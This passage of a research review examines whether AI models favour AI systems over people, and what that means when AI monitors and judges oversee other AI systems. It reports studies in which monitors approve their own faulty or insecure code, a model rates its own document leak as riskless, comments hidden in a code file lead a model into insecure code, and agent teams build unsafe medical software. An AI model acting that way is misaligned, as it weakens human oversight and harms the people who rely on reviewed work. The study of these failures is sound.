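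Another model wrote the documents in sets of four, with the same task and setting but different motives for the users. In one set, researchers use AI to review the literature. In the prosocial version, they make findings accessible to the public, and in the antisocial version, they leave out contrary evidence and mislead funders. In the other two, they want to advance their careers or just finish the task.

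The training changed the models' stated beliefs about users. In 98% of their answers, copies trained on antisocial documents agreed that people mainly use AI to exploit others, compared with 7% for the original model. They also attributed bad intent to 78% of harmless requests, while the original model and the other copies did so for at most 2%.

Kumar and colleagues then had the models play the trust game with a person, a person who regularly uses AI assistants, or an AI agent. The table shows the average amount each model sent to a stranger with no record. It also shows how much each model predicted, in a separate conversation, that it would get back if it sent all $10.

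| Further training | Sent to person | Sent to AI-assistant user | Sent to AI agent | Expected from person | Expected from AI-assistant user | Expected from AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.54 | $0.42 | $1.04 | $11.30 | $10.60 | $14.48 |
| Antisocial users | $3.47 | $3.01 | $5.29 | $9.73 | $7.04 | $8.83 |
| Antisocial users, without accounts of AI behaviour | $5.14 | $2.28 | $6.47 | $8.84 | $6.62 | $10.13 |
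| Misaligned AI | $2.90 | $4.40 | $1.97 | $7.52 | $9.55 | $9.86 |

Copies trained on prosocial documents expected more back from all three counterparts than copies trained on antisocial documents did. They also sent more to people and AI-assistant users, but the difference was smaller for AI agents.

The original model sent slightly more to a person than to an AI agent. Copies trained on documents about antisocial human users sent the most to AI agents, so a model may come to favour AI systems over some people without being trained on anything good about AI. The last row shows the opposite pattern in copies trained on text about AI systems with harmful goals, which sent $2.43 less to AI agents than to AI-assistant users.

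These gaps between AI agents and AI-assistant users are large relative to the variation between the three copies in each condition. The gaps between AI agents and people in general are not large by this measure, so the evidence for a preference for AI over people in general is weak. Every trained copy in the table also sent more than the original model to every counterpart, even those its documents portrayed badly, so differences between the trained copies are more informative than changes from the original.

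Expected repayment doesn't explain the transfers. The original model expected to get back more than $10 from all three counterparts but sent none of them more than $1.54. The first group of antisocial copies expected less from an AI agent than from a person, yet sent it more.

### What the distrust responded to

In another version, the models saw a record of ten earlier exchanges in which the other player had returned very little. The antisocial copies sent $0.08 when that player decided how much to return, but $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided, even though the player still kept whatever the device did not return. The original model sent similar amounts in the two cases, $3.93 and $3.64, and the prosocial copies sent $4.30 and $5.40.

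A player interested only in money would send little in either case, because the records are the same. The antisocial copies' choices seem to have depended on whether a person was responsible for the bad returns, much as people may mind betrayal more than bad luck.

A good record only partly removed the distrust. After ten generous exchanges, the antisocial copies sent $7.30 to a person but $3.70 to an AI-assistant user, while the prosocial copies sent both about $8.60. Employers in Bohren and colleagues' hiring experiment corrected their offers once they knew the true averages. The antisocial copies only partly corrected theirs, but they saw just one player's record and no figures for users in general.

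The documents might also have made the model worse in general rather than specifically distrustful. Its alignment rating on open-ended questions fell from 84 to 23 out of 100. In a simulated fishery, groups of four original models and one antisocial copy never kept the lake stocked for the full 12 months, while groups with a prosocial copy did so in 14 of 15 runs. However, the model also sent $7.19 to a device with a bad record, which it would not have done if it had merely become selfish.

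Gloomy text alone does not produce the whole pattern either. Copies trained on stories of misfortune that was nobody's fault also sent less money than the original model, but they did not become suspicious of users.

### How much text it takes, and a second model

A small share of antisocial documents changed the model's stated beliefs. Kumar and colleagues mixed about 130 different antisocial documents into ordinary web text, so that they made up 1% of the tokens (the words and word pieces a model reads). The model saw each document about three times. It then endorsed the antisocial claims in 64% of answers, compared with 13% after training on web text alone.

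Behaviour tracked the share of antisocial text less closely. The copies trained on 1% antisocial text sent an unfamiliar person $4.38 on average, and those trained only on antisocial text sent $3.51. This training came after the model's ordinary training and used about 43 million tokens. The same share of antisocial text spread through the trillions of tokens used in pretraining might have a different effect.

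The researchers repeated the experiment on OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open model from another developer, and most of the main results held. Antisocial copies sent an unfamiliar person $1.10, less than the original model ($2.30) or the prosocial copies ($3.40). However, they expected slightly more back than the prosocial copies did ($13.20 against $12.60), while in Qwen they had expected less. They again sent more to a device with a bad record than to a person with the same record ($3.50 against $1.50). The prosocial copies sent that device even more ($6.50), whereas in Qwen the antisocial copies had sent it more.

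The experiment shows that text about people can change how a model trusts them. It doesn't show that existing models acquired their biases this way, because the researchers wrote the documents to portray a single dominant motive, while real text about AI users is much more mixed. To trace an existing bias to its source, researchers would have to find the relevant text in a model's training data and train a comparable model without it.

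### Self-recognition and familiarity

A model could also favour AI-written text because it resembles the model's own. The best-known early evidence comes from Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng (2024). Long and Teplica summarise their results as showing that models could distinguish their own text from text by people and other models, and that fine-tuned models that were better at this also favoured their own text more. On this account, a model rates its own work higher because it recognises it.

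Koki Wataoka, Tsubasa Takahashi and Ryokan Ri (2024) proposed that models simply prefer familiar text, meaning text they find predictable. They measured this with perplexity:

*perplexity = exp(−average of ln p),*

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token before seeing it. If every token had a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2, and if every token had a probability of one quarter, it is 4. They found that models favoured low-perplexity text whoever had written it. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, so it benefits without the model having to recognise it.

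If recognition causes the bias, a model should favour only its own text, whereas familiarity should lead it to favour any predictable text, including text from other AI systems. Familiarity therefore better explains why the models in Żatuchin's analysis favoured other models' product descriptions almost as much as their own. It also fits the medical rankings by Ansari and colleagues, in which judges favoured answers from their own model family about as much as their own answers. Similarly, *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI judges favoured models that functioned like themselves.

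### Separating recognition from quality

Testing either account requires a control for quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the score a model gives its own answer with a trusted outside judgment of that answer. In some tasks a program can supply that judgment. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models judge whether computer code would pass particular tests, then ran the tests. They measured:

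*self-preference ratio = share of failed tests the judge wrongly passes in its own code ÷ the same share in unrelated models' code.*

GPT-5 wrongly gave a pass on 38% of the tests its own code had failed, but on only 1.9% of those that unrelated models' code had failed, a ratio of about 20. A ratio of 1 would mean no self-preference. Part of the gap arises because better models make mistakes that are harder to spot. When the researchers compared GPT-5 with three models of similar ability, using only tests that both GPT-5 and the other model had failed, the ratio was still between 5 and 12.

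Pombal and colleagues also asked nine open models whether they recognised their own outputs. On the code, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs the models recognised and 0.72 for those they didn't, as the recognition account predicts. On an instruction-following test, the ratios were 1.16 and 1.09, too close to distinguish.

The medical answers gave some support to the familiarity explanation. The ratio was 1.03 for the quarter of answers with the lowest perplexity and 0.17 for the quarter with the highest. The same ratios for the other two tasks were too noisy to interpret.

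The result for code could also arise without any preference. A model that misreads a problem while writing code may misread it the same way while checking the code. It would then miss its own mistakes, and probably those of closely related models, even if it could not tell who had made them. Recognition could still predict which mistakes it misses, because the code that a model most readily recognises as its own may also contain its most characteristic mistakes.

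### Removing the writing style

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed the models' own writing style by having ten recent models choose from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences. Each model made 30 selections of 20 story elements. The models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing who had made them. The choices still differed enough for a simple classifier to identify the right model 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

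Seven models gave their own selections higher average scores, by as much as 1.09 points. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, but nearly every other judge also gave its selections some of the highest scores. The average self-preference was 0.003 points after adjusting for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluding two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. Individual judges still differed considerably, so this average may combine judges that favoured their own selections with others that did the opposite.

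This result fits the view that self-preference depends on writing style, which could work through familiarity or recognition. Chae and colleagues take it as evidence against familiarity, since each model should have found its own selections the most familiar. That conclusion is too strong, because the familiarity account concerns how predictable a text is, and the researchers gave every model the same sentences without measuring their perplexity.

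In a second experiment, the researchers labelled selections of similar quality as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model". The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points compared with the other label, regardless of who had made the selection. For full research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by only 0.20 points on a 10-point scale and lowered the score for feasibility.

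Eight of the ten judges scored a selection lower when it was labelled as another language model's work than when it had no label. This is evidence against solidarity among AI systems. However, no selections were labelled as human work, so the judges might have marked down a human's work just as much or more.

These results seem to conflict with the medical rankings, where revealing the models' names slightly reduced self-preference. One likely reason is that models often can't identify their own names, whereas "your own" explicitly marks the work as theirs.

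### Two kinds of recognition

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found evidence that models recognise their own text in two separate ways, which may explain why the earlier studies disagreed. The first shows up in a model's uncertainty about the next token, measured by entropy:

*entropy = −Σ p ln p,*

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and 0.69 when it is torn evenly between two tokens. The researchers had five models read answers to the same 20 questions, and each model had the lowest entropy when reading its own. This was also true when all five models wrote and read as pirates or scientists. Part of the effect came from an internal signal that tracked how surprising the latest token was, so this kind of recognition is closely related to familiarity.

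The second kind is a model's explicit judgment. The researchers wrote the opening words of some of Llama 3.1 70B's answers and asked the model whether anyone had inserted text. When they altered its stored representation of the question so that it no longer matched the answer, the model wrongly reported an insertion. Changing only the part of this representation linked to surprise had no effect. The model seems to compare the answer with what it would have written based on that representation. This mechanism seems to differ from the one that lowers its entropy.

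A model could thus find a text familiar without judging it to be its own, or the reverse. G. and Lindsey did not measure whether either kind of recognition makes a model rate the text higher. A researcher could test this by altering each signal separately while the model grades its own and other models' answers.

### Attitudes copied from people

Models learn from human writing, which contains both distrust of machines and loyalty to one's own group. Copying the distrust would make a model favour humans over AI systems, while copying the loyalty would make it favour whichever group it takes itself to belong to, which would often be AI systems.

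The best evidence that models copy in-group loyalty from human text comes from *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2023). The researchers had 56 models complete sentences beginning "We are" or "They are" and used another program to classify each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. The odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative one were 115% higher after "They are". In the human-written web text that developers commonly use for pretraining, the figures were 68% and 69%. Most of the models did not differ significantly from the human average.

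Hu and colleagues then trained 12 older models further on posts by US Republicans and Democrats, which raised the figures for these models from 86% to 361% and from 82% to 550%. When they removed every positive "we" sentence and every negative "they" sentence from the posts, the bias in the smallest GPT-2 model returned to about its original level or below. This is direct evidence that models copy group attitudes from their training text.

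But "we" in these sentences usually means a group of people, so the experiment doesn't show that models regard AI systems as their group. If a model has learned only a general habit of loyalty, its preference should follow whatever identity the prompt assigns. Soffer and colleagues found something similar: models assigned to an arbitrary group followed its members much more than outsiders. A stronger test would tell the same model that it was a human, an AI or neither, then have it deal with both humans and AI systems. A loyal model should reverse its preference when its assigned identity changes from human to AI, while a model that has copied distrust of AI should favour the human each time.

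The evidence that models copied people's distrust of AI is less direct. In 2024, Bo and colleagues found that models tended to favour human experts most on the tasks where people did too. Chae and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Marioriyad and colleagues, in which AI judges preferred work labelled as an expert's, followed by a human's, an LLM's and then an unknown author's. The models could have learned this order from human writing or in post-training.

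### What post-training changes

Researchers can separate the effects of post-training from those of pretraining by comparing an assistant with the base model it came from. Hu and colleagues compared base and instruction-trained models of the same size in three pairs of model families. Instruction training significantly reduced hostility towards "them" but not warmth towards "us".

This fits Wang and colleagues' explanation for their allocation results. They argue that group bias comes from patterns in human text, while the even treatment of humans comes from a separate norm that becomes active when an agent recognises its counterpart as human. They did not test this explanation, because they studied only a finished assistant, not its base model. Hu and colleagues' comparison supports it only loosely, because it measured the tone of sentences about unspecified groups.

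Post-training could also make models appear to favour humans by teaching them to defer to users. *Whose Norms?* (2026) found that the assistant versions of Llama and Qwen were more willing than their base models to allow a person's stated preference. The study links this to the developers' stated aim of making the models helpful, but could not establish the cause without access to the models' full training data.

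Because most users are human, a habit of deferring to users can look like a preference for humans. To tell the two apart, a researcher could put an AI system in the user's role and have a person's messages reach the model through a tool. A similar test could show whether a model defers to human experts because training rewarded it for agreeing with credible sources. If so, it should also defer to an AI system with the same credentials.

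Self-recognition also seems to depend on post-training. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024) found that the chat version of Llama 3 8B could distinguish its own text from human text, while the base version could do so barely or not at all. G. and Lindsey traced the change through four published stages of OLMo-3 32B. The base model's entropy was about the same for its own text and other models' text. After training on example answers, entropy was lower for the model's own text, but only where the text appeared as the assistant's turn. Training on preferred and rejected answers extended the effect to other positions, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers strengthened it.

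If self-preference depends on this kind of recognition, it should be weak in base models and grow during post-training. If the base model already had a strong preference for AI text, that preference would need another explanation, such as quality or general familiarity.

Post-training may also affect what models assume about people. In an exploratory comparison, Kumar and colleagues asked different versions of OLMo why people use AI assistants. Answers from an early version, which had just enough chat training to respond to the questions, emphasised completing tasks. Answers from the final version emphasised people's legitimate self-interest, as did those from all five leading models in a separate survey.

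OLMo would be a good model for tracing a bias towards or against AI systems, because its developers publish its intermediate versions. A researcher could give every version the same allocation task with human and AI recipients and see when a preference first appears. The base model would need worked examples in the prompt to show it the format, so the versions trained as assistants should get the same examples.

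### Experiments that could separate the causes

| Possible cause | Prediction | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| How training text portrays each group | The model treats a group worse after reading bad things about it | Train copies on matched documents that differ only in whether humans or AI systems behave badly |
| Self-recognition | The model favours only text it recognises as its own | Paraphrase the model's text until it no longer recognises it, while keeping the quality the same |
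| Familiarity | The model favours any predictable text, including human text | Compare human and AI texts of equal quality and equal perplexity |
| Shared mistakes | The model misses errors it would make itself, whoever made them | Put the model's typical errors into code written by people |
| Loyalty copied from people | The preference follows the model's assigned identity | Tell the model it is a human, an AI or neither, and vary the counterpart |
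| Distrust of AI copied from people | The model favours humans whatever its assigned identity | Use the same identity test, with equal credentials and records for both counterparts |
| A learned norm of fairness to humans | Even treatment of humans appears or strengthens during post-training | Repeat the allocation task at each stage of an open model's training |
| Deference to users | The preference follows the user's role, whoever fills it | Put an AI in the user's role and send a human's messages through a tool |

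## What the bias means when AI systems oversee AI systems

Companies already use AI systems to review code, grade answers and judge whether an agent's next action is safe. Much of the work under review comes from other AI systems. A reviewer that judges AI work more leniently lets more of its faults through. An agent with the same bias would give less weight to advice from people and choose them less often as suppliers.

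### Why a second AI reviewer may add little

Suppose an AI reviewer misses 10% of the faults in human work and 15% of those in AI work. If each set of work contains 1,000 faults, the reviewer misses 100 in the human work and 150 in the AI work.

An AI reviewer may miss more faults in AI work than in human work because those faults are harder to see, not because it favours AI. For example, a wrong calculation can be harder to spot in tidy, well-commented code than in messy code. Researchers could test this by planting the same faults in both kinds of work, or by measuring how many faults human reviewers miss in each.

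Whatever the cause, the natural remedy is a second reviewer. If its misses had nothing to do with the first reviewer's, it would miss 15% of the 150 remaining faults and leave only 22 or 23. But two models from one family tend to miss the same faults. A standard measure of this overlap, which Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, describe and refine, is

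*k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).*

Here agreement means that both reviewers catch a fault or both miss it. The value is 0 for reviewers with unrelated misses and 1 for reviewers that miss exactly the same faults. If each reviewer misses a share *m* of the faults, the share that gets past both is

*m² + k × m × (1 − m).*

| Overlap (*k*) | Faults left in AI work | Faults left in human work | Difference |
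|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.5 | 10 | 12.5 |
| 0.3 | 61 | 37 | 24 |
| 0.6 | 99 | 64 | 35 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 91 | 46 |

With an overlap of 0.6, the second reviewer catches only 51 of the 150 faults that the first one missed in the AI work.

Real models do share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. The 60% describes which mistake two models make once both are wrong, not how often they go wrong together, so it isn't a value of *k*, but it does suggest that their errors have common causes. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, and Goel and colleagues found the same trend.

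*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports an experiment close to the worked case. It used 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors in total. One review by the same model found 56 of the errors. A second review by that model raised the total to 64, while a second review by GPT-5.4 instead raised it to 85.

This result is weaker evidence for mixing model families than it appears, because the experiment can't separate the value of a different reviewer from the value of a better one. GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer and found 64 errors by itself. On the items with complete data, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. The records of the same-model reviews also lack the raw output needed to verify them.

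### Grading one's own and related models' work

The invented miss rates of 10% and 15% are optimistic for code. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), ten recent models reviewed code without knowing who had written it. For each author model, the researchers paired each of 109 wrong solutions with a correct solution to the same request by the same model, using hidden tests to establish which was correct. The reviewers could write and run their own tests, but their verdicts were right only 53% of the time.

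| Reviewer | Accepted its own wrong code | Accepted other models' wrong code |
|---|---|---|
| Three GPT models | 68–82% | 37–52% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94% | 88% |
| GLM-5.3 | 98% | 94% |

The other four models showed no clear difference, although they accepted nearly everything, which left little room for one.

Part of the pattern probably comes from models missing the same mistakes when they check code as when they write it. But the GPT models also rejected 14–34% of their own correct solutions, compared with 45–61% of other models' correct solutions, and missed mistakes wouldn't explain that difference. The models may have approved code that solved the problem as they would have and rejected code that solved it differently. That would make them lenient towards their own work without any loyalty to it, but users would get the same faulty code as if the models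 were loyal.

Judges also favour models from their own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, judges from four open model families compared answers by other models. With answer quality held fixed, a family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the other three. Switching from a balanced panel to a different mix of judges changed the winner in 18.5% of comparisons. On HealthBench, a test of medical chat answers, Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference could move a model's score by up to 10 points, which may be enough to reorder the leading models.

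A judge can also favour a model it has helped to train. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. The three large models (the teachers) then judged contests between the smaller ones (the students). The leakage score is the percentage by which the win rate a teacher gives its own student exceeds the average of the win rates that both students' teachers give that student. If a student wins 62% of contests according to its own teacher and 38% according to the other, the average is 50% and the score is 24%, because 62 is 24% higher than 50.

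The scores for the two kinds of student were 24% and 28% between GPT-4o and Gemini, 16% and 22% between Llama and Gemini, and only about 0% and 2% between GPT-4o and Llama. Both teachers judged the same answers, so differences in quality can't explain the large scores. The near-zero scores may mean that GPT-4o and Llama rate similar writing highly. Developers rarely disclose whose output they trained on, so a company that picks a judge with a different name from the model being judged may not know that the two are related.

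A judge model tends to give higher marks to models that resemble it, even when they come from a different family. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Across all nine judges, similarity predicted higher marks even after controlling for accuracy.

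Not every test finds a family bias. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), a GPT-5.4 judge scored GPT-5.4's explanations at 0.48 and Gemini's at 0.60, while a Gemini 3.1 judge scored them at 0.58 and 0.67. The Gemini judge gave both models higher scores. On another measure, each judge scored its own family slightly higher, but the ranking of the models stayed the same.

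### Monitors that approve their own actions

Some agents check their own actions before carrying them out. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models judged the same action differently when it appeared in the conversation as something they had just done than when it appeared in a user's message in a new conversation.

The effect was large in some settings. In one, comments hidden in a code file had led the model to write insecure code. The model was five times as likely to approve that code when reviewing it in the same conversation. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when it had leaked the documents itself. Shifts that large in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

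Khullar and colleagues also measured how well GPT-5 could tell its working code from its failing code. When it rated the code in a new conversation, it gave a randomly chosen working solution a higher score than a randomly chosen failing one 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when it wrote and rated the code in one reply, where it was more lenient, mostly toward the failing solutions.

The bias was strongest when the model really had written the code and the conversation presented it as the model's own. Telling a model "you wrote this" had little effect alone, usually less than half a point out of ten. A preference for familiar style can't explain the result, because the text was the same in both conditions. The bias looks more like defending an earlier decision than favouring AI systems, and a simple remedy is to do the review in a new conversation.

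### When the AI advisers agree and a human objects

An agent may consult several AI systems and one person. Whether it should side with the majority depends on how independent the AI systems are.

Take a yes-or-no question on which the agent has no prior opinion. Three AI advisers, each right 80% of the time, say yes, and a human who is right 90% of the time says no. If the advisers err independently, each one multiplies the odds of yes by 4 (80 ÷ 20), and the human divides them by 9 (90 ÷ 10):

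*4 × 4 × 4 ÷ 9 ≈ 7 to 1 in favour of yes.*

If the three are copies that always give the same answer, they count as a single adviser, and the odds are 4 to 9, so the human is more than twice as likely to be right. An agent that counts three votes without checking whether they come from copies will overrule the human in both cases, even if it has no preference for AI.

*We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) similarly reports that, in an experiment with 2,880 scenarios, different models voting on the same evidence approved 62.9% of risky proposals, compared with 22.9% when the system drew on independent sources. Models also give weight to a majority simply because it is a majority. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), even the model that best resisted a claimed consensus got only 87.5% of factual judgements right under that pressure. As Soffer and colleagues found, a lone human dissenter may not weaken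 the majority's influence unless the models reason first.

### Teams in which no agent takes responsibility

When one agent lets another's fault pass, the cause may be diffusion of responsibility, even if it looks like solidarity. No agent treats dealing with the fault as its job. The classic finding in social psychology is that bystanders are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present.

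*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching 95% of cases and a cost limit that made this impossible, so the agents had to choose what to sacrifice.

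Teams of agents built less safe programs than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. The gap didn't grow with capability in another task, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap in that task, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

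To find the cause, the researchers had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished sepsis program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. Across the models, single agents caught 24.1 points more cases than teams, and the gap shrank to 3.9 points among runs that were alike in these three respects. On this measure, diffusion of responsibility accounts for 84% of the gap:

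*(24.1 − 3.9) ÷ 24.1 ≈ 84%.*

The calculation doesn't show motives, since an agent protecting a teammate might also leave a fault alone. The model reading the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support every label with a quotation. In the recommender task, the same behaviours explained the gap consistently for only one of the five models.

The results of reorganising the teams are better evidence against favouritism. Giving one programmer responsibility for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change anyone's code, raised the share of cases caught by 26.4 percentage points on average. The teammates were still copies of the same model, so any loyalty among them should have remained. Adding a written safety specification helped further and gave the most reliable results. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when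 the researchers told them to look for safety problems in the whole system.

No humans worked in these teams. To test for favouritism directly, researchers could replace half of the programmers with people and check whether the safety lead corrected the people's code more readily than the agents' code.

### Markets run by AI buyers

If AI buyers prefer products that AI systems describe, human sellers may lose customers even if their products are no worse. Laurito and colleagues discuss two possible effects that they did not measure. They compare the cost of AI writing help to a tax on entering the market. They also consider a future in which the owners of the best models keep them for their own AI traders, and people who can't match those traders' writing trade largely among themselves.

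A small bias could still have a large effect if it recurs at every stage of a sale. Suppose an AI system ranks the search results, another draws up a shortlist, another compares the finalists, and another approves the purchase. If a human-written listing gets through each stage 45% of the time and an equally good AI-written one 55% of the time, the human-written listing makes fewer than half as many sales:

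*(45 ÷ 55)⁴ ≈ 0.45.*

The calculation assumes that each stage repeats the bias in full. Sellers could also avoid the bias by using a chatbot, and once they all did, the bias would no longer favour some of them over others.

When models make the same errors, some people can be rejected everywhere, even if no model favours AI. In a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, each employer interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Every firm was filling the same job, and some of those applicants were probably poor candidates for it, so not all of the 20% is unfair. But if one model ranks a good candidate too low, the others may do the same.

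### Remedies and their limits

Hiding authorship removes the effect of labels, but a reviewer can still respond to style or to a familiar way of solving a problem. Cuadron and Gupta removed every identifying detail from the code, and the GPT models still accepted far more of their own faulty solutions.

**Reviewers from other model families** make it less likely that models will miss the same errors, but they vary in quality. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed drafts by OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5. Claude fixed 26 failing drafts and broke 5 working ones. With the roles reversed, Codex fixed 3 of Claude's drafts and broke 13, which was worse than no review. When Codex reviewed its own drafts, it fixed 21 and broke 6, so using a reviewer from another family explains little of Claude's success with those drafts.

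Larger panels have similar limits. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among judges from five model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different type of AI judge. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer from another model family still needs an outside statement of what the code should do, because otherwise it is only checking one model's guess against another's.

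An outside check can be very simple. Cuadron and Gupta had agents work through chains of 20 coding requests, each building on the code from the last. On average, the agents completed 51% of the chains by themselves and 59% when a message after each failure told them only that verification had failed. Naming the failed test helped more than repeating the bare message. False alarms did little harm. When one in ten correct submissions was wrongly rejected, the completion rate fell by at most two points.

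**Seeded items** let a company measure its reviewer's bias. It mixes human and AI work containing known faults into the normal queue and counts how many the reviewer misses in each. Telling a 10% miss rate from a 15% one, with the usual 80% power, takes about 680 faults of each kind:

*(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 680.*

Running two reviewers on the same items also gives the value of *k*, so the company can tell whether the second one is worth paying for. The choice of faults matters because an error that a person inserts into AI-written code may be easier for the model to spot than one it would make itself. Khullar and colleagues warn that fixed examples from elsewhere can make a monitor look more reliable than it is when judging its own actions. It is better to collect each model's natural mistakes, as Cuadron and Gupta did.

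**Human appeal** helps people whose work an AI reviewer has wrongly rejected, if they learn of the rejection. A job applicant usually does, but a seller whose product an AI buyer passed over may never know it was compared with another. Appeals also don't catch faults that the reviewer has approved. In the worked case, no one would appeal against the 150 faults that got through in the AI work, so people would also have to check a random sample of approved work. These checkers should reach their own verdict before they see the reviewer's, or they may adopt it.

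Developers can also tell a model how to treat other AI systems. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to apply the same values and judgement to AI systems as to humans in the same role, while allowing for relevant differences. Claude should treat instructions from an agent that has no authority over it as information rather than orders. It should not help other AI systems, including copies of itself, to escape human oversight, and it should evaluate and monitor them without special leniency.

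These rules cover deliberate favouritism, such as inflating a peer's score to prevent its shutdown. They can't do much about a bias that works without the model knowing whose work it is judging. In the blind review, Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released eight months after the constitution, accepted its own faulty code about 15 percentage points more often than other models' faulty code.

### When the AI is the better judge

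A biased reviewer can still be the best one available. Suppose an unbiased human reviewer misses 30% of all faults. Out of 1,000 faults in human work and 1,000 in AI work, the human misses 600, while a biased AI reviewer misses 250. Replacing the AI with the human would remove the bias but let through 350 more faults.

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites a 2024 study by McAleese and colleagues in which AI critics caught more bugs in AI-written code than unaided people did. The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with a critic made fewer of these false reports than the critic did alone.

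A rule that humans always prevail would also have drawbacks, because it would pass on every human error. In the advice experiments, models often abandoned correct answers when supposed human experts gave wrong ones. Kim and colleagues found that an AI judge underrates models more accurate than itself, because it marks their correct answers wrong when its own answers are wrong. A human judge who relies only on their own answers would make the same mistake about a more accurate AI.

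People can still add a lot as second reviewers, even when they are less accurate than AI reviewers. In the worked case, the AI reviewer misses 150 faults in the AI work. A second AI reviewer with an overlap of 0.6 leaves 99 of them. A human who misses 30% of faults, independently of the AI, leaves 45. Full independence is unlikely because some faults are hard for everyone to see, but the human would still be the better choice if they missed less than 66% of the faults the first AI reviewer missed.
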